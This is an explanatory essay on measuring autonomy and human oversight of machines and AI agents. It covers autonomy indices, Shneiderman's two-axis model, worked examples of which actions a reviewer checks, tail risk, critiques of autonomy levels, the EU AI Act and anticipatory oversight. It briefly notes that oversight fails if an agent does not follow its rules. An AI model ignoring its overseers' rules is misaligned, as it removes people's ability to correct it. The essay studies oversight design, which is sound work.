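*A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) lists several other formulas. Seth's index (2010) measures how much a system's own past helps predict what it does next, beyond what outside events predict. Hrabia and colleagues (2015) score six abilities, including planning and learning, and combine the results. Meakin (2021) measures autonomy as the share of changes in a system's surroundings that it handles without its supervisor.

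These indices can rank two agents in opposite orders. Suppose a faulty refund agent repeats its last decision whatever the customer writes. It would score high on Seth's index because its own past predicts its behaviour almost perfectly. A good agent would score lower because it responds to each message. But the good agent would probably score higher on Meakin's measure, because a clerk would have to correct it less often.

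Pittman objects that existing measures of autonomy need information from the designers or a formal test, and someone who meets an unknown vehicle has neither. He proposes measuring the *edit distance* between the vehicle's actions and what a person would do, which is the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. A larger distance means a higher level of autonomy. A car that turned a corner exactly as a person would has a distance of 0 and is at level 1, the lowest on his scale. Pittman presents the idea as a theoretical framework and has not tested it on real vehicles.

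Autonomy and oversight are hard to put on one scale partly because of the word "autonomy". *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* (2024) calls the term conceptually ambiguous and notes that many papers use it only as a label for a class of robots, as in "autonomous vehicle".

### Automation and control as two axes

None of these indices measures whether a person could stop the machine. The ten-level scale of 1978 puts automation and human control at opposite ends of one line, so more automation means less human control. Shneiderman (2020) rejects this in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. He puts automation and human control on separate axes and argues that good design can often achieve a high level of both.

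A phone camera is one of his examples. It sets the aperture, focuses and compensates for shaking hands, while the user frames the picture, sees it in advance and can tap the screen to change the focus. He also describes four ways to give pain relief after surgery:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Low human control** | A drip gives a fixed dose | A machine chooses doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |
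| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger, within fixed limits | The patient squeezes a trigger, software adapts the dose to the patient and prevents overdoses, and staff monitor the pumps |

Shneiderman would keep some machines out of the last group. Airbags and pacemakers have to act too quickly for anyone to intervene, and people who play the piano want to do it themselves. He also warns against too much automation, as in the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots had no training in overriding an automatic system that their manual did not mention, and against too much human control, as in a car that starts for a drunk driver. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) also treats over-automation and over-control as separate risks.

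The main objection is that, in the best examples, the person and the machine control different decisions. The camera's user chooses where to point it, and the software chooses the aperture. A person and a machine conflict when both have a claim to the same decision. Pain pumps typically block a second dose for 6 to 10 minutes. If a patient squeezes the trigger during that time, either the patient's request or the pump's block has to take priority, so giving more authority to one takes it from the other.

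Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, find the same conflict in AI agents. Their example is a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour, drafting replies and declining minor requests. If it handled 40 and she took 90 seconds to check each one, checking would take the full hour. She would have full control but would not save the time she used the agent to save.

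The conflict is weaker when a person has the power to intervene but seldom uses it. Oversight requires only that someone be able to decide, approve or correct something, while a machine's autonomy falls when someone actually does so. Suppose an agent handles a shop's refunds, and the shop holds each one for a day so that a clerk can cancel it. If the clerk cancels 3 in 100, the agent settles the other 97 alone, though the clerk could have stopped any of them. The drawbacks are the day's delay and the demand on the clerk's attention.

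Human attention also links the two axes in practice. *From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) uses the term "automation conundrum" for the loss of awareness and readiness to take over that can come with more autonomous and reliable systems. The evidence for this loss is mixed, but where it occurs, raising automation without changing the controls still reduces human control. In those cases, autonomy and oversight are two quantities but not independent. Shneiderman acknowledges that both axes still need objective measures.

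### Two agents that are both 90% autonomous

One simple measure of autonomy is the share of actions that nobody reviews. As the refund example showed, systems with the same share can have very different costs, and the gap can be much wider when a few actions carry most of the risk.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions. Ten are risky, with a 30% chance of being wrong, and 90 are safe, with a 0.1% chance. Each error costs 100. With no reviews, the expected harm is

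10 × 0.3 × 100 + 90 × 0.001 × 100 = 300 + 9 = 309.

A perfect reviewer has time to check ten actions. If they check the risky ones, the remaining harm is 9. If they check ten safe ones, the remaining harm is 300 + 80 × 0.001 × 100 = 308. The table adds a penalty of 2 per review.

| Actions reviewed | Share unreviewed | Expected harm left | Harm plus review costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 309 | 309 |
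| Ten safe ones | 90% | 308 | 328 |
| Ten at random | 90% | 278.1 | 298.1 |
| The ten risky ones | 90% | 9 | 29 |
| All 100 | 0% | 0 | 200 |

The middle three systems are all "90% autonomous", but one has the lowest total cost in the table and another has the highest. A rule requiring people to review at least 10% of actions would permit all three. A manager who wanted quick reviews might choose to review the ten safe actions because they are easy to check.

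Weighting actions by their expected harm would separate these systems. The share of expected harm that escapes review is 2.9% if the reviewer checks the risky actions and 99.7% if they check ten safe ones. But calculating the weighted share requires an estimate of how likely each kind of error is and how much harm it would do, while the unweighted share requires only a count of actions. The weighted share also measures how well people choose what to review, and no longer shows how much the machine does alone.

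### What an expected value hides

Expected harm reflects both the machine's errors and the quality of the review, but as a single scale it can give frequent small losses the same score as a remote chance of ruin.

In the example, the 90 unreviewed safe actions cause an expected harm of 9 per batch of 100 actions. Imagine a different agent that makes no small errors but has a one-in-a-million chance per batch of losing 9 million. Its expected harm is also 9. Over 10,000 batches, the two compare as follows:

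| | Small errors | Rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Typical loss | About 90,000 | 0 |
| Chance of losing over 1 million | Practically zero | About 1% |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of cases | About 98,000 | 9 million |

A shop with 1 million in reserve would survive the small errors but would have about a 1% chance of bankruptcy with the second agent. The shop could keep using expected value if it counted bankruptcy as worse than the money lost, or it could set a separate limit on the worst cases. Both approaches work only if someone knows about the danger. If the shop tested the second agent for 10,000 batches, it would have a 99% chance of seeing no loss and might conclude that the agent was harmless.

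An expected value also depends on whose losses it counts. Suppose the 90 "safe" actions delete old customer accounts. A wrong deletion costs the shop 100 in staff time, but the customer loses business records worth 40,000. The shop could honestly report an expected loss that counts only its own costs, and a customer could still object to that figure. If the calculation includes the customer's loss, each unreviewed deletion has an expected harm of about 40, compared with 30 for each risky action, so the reviewer should check deletions first.

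The machine's own values can be a poor guide too, as with the refund agent whose programming error made every payment look worthwhile.

### Critics of levels

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) argues that autonomy has at least two dimensions. *Self-sufficiency* is a machine's ability to take care of itself, and *self-directedness* is its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-directedness. They could do a good deal alone, but a large team of engineers directed them closely because failure would have been so costly. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite mistake, over-trust, is giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify.

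A single scale cannot show whether a designer has given a machine too much or too little independence for its capability. A capable rover that waits for orders and a weak program with no supervision might both end up near the middle. Bradshaw and colleagues therefore deny that levels of autonomy can be consistently ranked, since a machine can be low on one dimension and high on the other. Matching independence to capability is not enough either, because a highly capable and independent machine can still be hard for the people working with it to understand and predict.

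Antsaklis's formula avoids part of this criticism because it defines autonomy relative to particular goals and conditions. But it counts the intervention a system *needs*, so it would score a closely managed rover on what the rover could have done alone. It measures self-sufficiency but not how much freedom the machine has.

The US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the Department of Defense abandon levels of autonomy. The board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, had reviewed many studies of levels that the department had funded. It objected that a mission involves several functions at once, each with its own division of labour between human and machine. A drone might follow its route automatically while a person operates its camera, so it has no single level of autonomy.

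The board's larger complaint was that planners had used the levels as a roadmap. They invested in computer functions that would move a vehicle up the scale and neglected the people who had to work with it, which produced brittle designs that needed more staff. The board also describes how planners expected to keep 20 surveillance drone patrols going, then faced a demand for 85, day and night. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single patrol, and a level that describes only the aircraft leaves them out.

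The Defense Science Board argues mainly against using autonomy levels as development targets. It accepts that Sheridan's levels were a way to describe how a person and a machine were interacting at a given time, and blames later readers for treating them as milestones.

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) make a different objection to what they call the "levels of autonomy" fallacy. They examined 11 legal and policy frameworks and found that several treat autonomy as a matter of degree. They argue that chatbots and agents differ in structure. An agent's software runs in a loop in which the model produces text, the software turns it into an instruction for a tool, the tool runs, and the result goes back to the model. On this view, removing human oversight from a chatbot without tools does not make it an agent.

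Osmond and Jego are right that this difference matters. A regulator who looked only at how closely people supervise a system would place an unattended chatbot at the same level as an unattended payment agent. But agents that run in loops can still differ by degree in how many of their actions wait for approval. Osmond and Jego use levels themselves when they warn that defining agentic AI as level 4 or 5 would exempt level 3 agents, which already have the tools and the loop.

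### Why laws and contracts use simple categories

Laws and contracts need tests that people can apply even when they disagree about the numbers. A shop and its software supplier might argue for months about whether an agent errs on 1% or 5% of refunds, but they can quickly check whether it waits for a signature before paying. Categories also give people a shared vocabulary. According to an article from Technology and Society, a scheme that points in only one direction is a poor roadmap for self-driving vehicles, but people do need ways to describe, compare and categorise new technologies.

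Researchers in human factors disagree about whether levels are also useful for design. Wickens (2017) argues in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying some parts of the degree-of-automation model and elaborating others can answer some of the doubts about it. Jamieson and Skraaning question whether the model predicts operators' performance well enough to guide designers. This disagreement matters much less for a contract, because "the agent must wait for approval" is a clear condition even if nobody can predict how well the approver will perform.

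The European Union's AI Act uses autonomy levels only loosely. Its definition of an AI system, which Osmond and Jego quote, covers machines that operate with "varying levels of autonomy". The phrase helps determine which systems the law covers, but the definition does not number the levels or attach duties to them. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, with measures proportionate to the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use.

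That wording treats autonomy and oversight as separate, and makes autonomy one of three factors in deciding how much oversight is enough. This helps distinguish the two agents that are both 90% autonomous. If oversight had to match only the level of autonomy, the same ten reviews might satisfy the law in both cases. Since it must also match the risks, reviewing ten safe actions and ignoring the risky ones would be hard to defend. This flexibility also leaves companies uncertain, because they cannot look up a number that defines "commensurate".

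A contract can be more exact by naming the actions it covers. "People must review 10% of actions" is easy to satisfy with useless reviews. "A clerk must approve any refund that has no matching order record before the agent pays it" is about as easy to check and much harder to evade.

### Profiles

The four-stage model replaces a single autonomy level with a profile of four levels, one for each stage. A broader profile for a refund agent might include the share of payments that go out unreviewed, the expected harm from those payments, the largest possible loss, the share of bad payments the clerk catches, and the time it takes to stop the agent. In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley gives each function of a system its own level, which can change during a task.

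Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) do something similar for AI agents in the Singapore Consensus, a report with more than 100 contributors. Its companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents' risks, including least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), interruptibility, legibility and human oversight. Keeping these separate is useful because an agent may be easy to interrupt but so hard to understand that nobody knows when to interrupt it. The executive summary still refers to agents' "autonomy levels" rising, a convenient shorthand for a general trend.

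As with the four-stage profiles, each of two systems may be better on some measures, and every added measure makes it less likely that one system is better on all of them. If the measures were independent and the two systems were equally likely to be better on each, one system would be better on both of two measures half the time, on all of five about 6% of the time, and on all of ten about 0.2% of the time. In practice, systems that do well on one measure tend to do well on others, so one system should be better on every measure more often than this. But anyone choosing between them will often still need to decide which measures matter most.

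### Permitted levels for each action

An organisation can also set a limit for each kind of action. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, suggest three tiers based on risk. An AI system may decide alone on low-risk, routine work such as data entry. On moderate-risk work such as online content moderation, it proposes decisions under human supervision. On high-risk work such as surgery, it only supports a person who decides. Competence-aware systems set limits more finely, with permitted levels for each action in each state.

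An auditor can test such limits one at a time, and the limits leave the machine free to act where errors do little harm. But a list of permitted actions can allow harm that builds up over many actions. The research-group leader's agent might decline 30 requests from the same collaborator over a few months. Each refusal is reasonable, but together they could end the partnership.

Baum and colleagues propose *anticipatory oversight* for cases like this. The person sets rules, values and conditions for asking before the agent starts work, then inspects its records and revises the rules. The research-group leader might tell the agent to ask before it declines a third request from the same person. She can influence every message without having to read them all, so her control no longer competes with the agent's autonomy at each step. Baum and colleagues intend this to supplement intervention during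 the work, since the rules also include when the agent must stop and ask. Oversight can still fail if the rules are wrong, the software translates them badly, the agent does not follow them, or the later inspection misses the problem.

### Trade-off curves

A *trade-off curve* shows how much harm remains for each amount of oversight, and it can be drawn before anyone decides what the oversight is worth. For the 100 actions in the earlier example, the curve depends on the order in which a perfect reviewer checks them.

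| Number of reviews | Harm left, riskiest first | Harm left, random order | Harm left, safest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 309 | 309 | 309 |
| 10 | 9 | 278.1 | 308 |
| 50 | 5 | 154.5 | 304 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Checking the riskiest actions first never leaves more harm than the other orders, so it is the best order whatever a review costs. On the curve, each of the first ten reviews prevents an expected harm of 30 and each later one prevents 0.1, so ten reviews are best at any cost per review between 0.1 and 30. A manager who values the clerk's time at 2 per review and one who values it at 20 would choose the same policy, although they would disagree about its total cost.

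Curves can also show when the choice of agent depends on the oversight available. Suppose a second agent also takes 100 actions, each with a 1% chance of an error that causes 100 units of harm. Its expected harm is 100 with no reviews and falls by 1 with each review. The first agent's expected harm starts at 309 and falls by 30 with each of the first ten reviews. After seven reviews, the first agent's expected harm is 99 and the second's is 93. After eight, the first's is 69 and the second's is 92. A shop should therefore choose the second agent if its clerk can check at most seven actions, and the first if the clerk can check 8 to 99.
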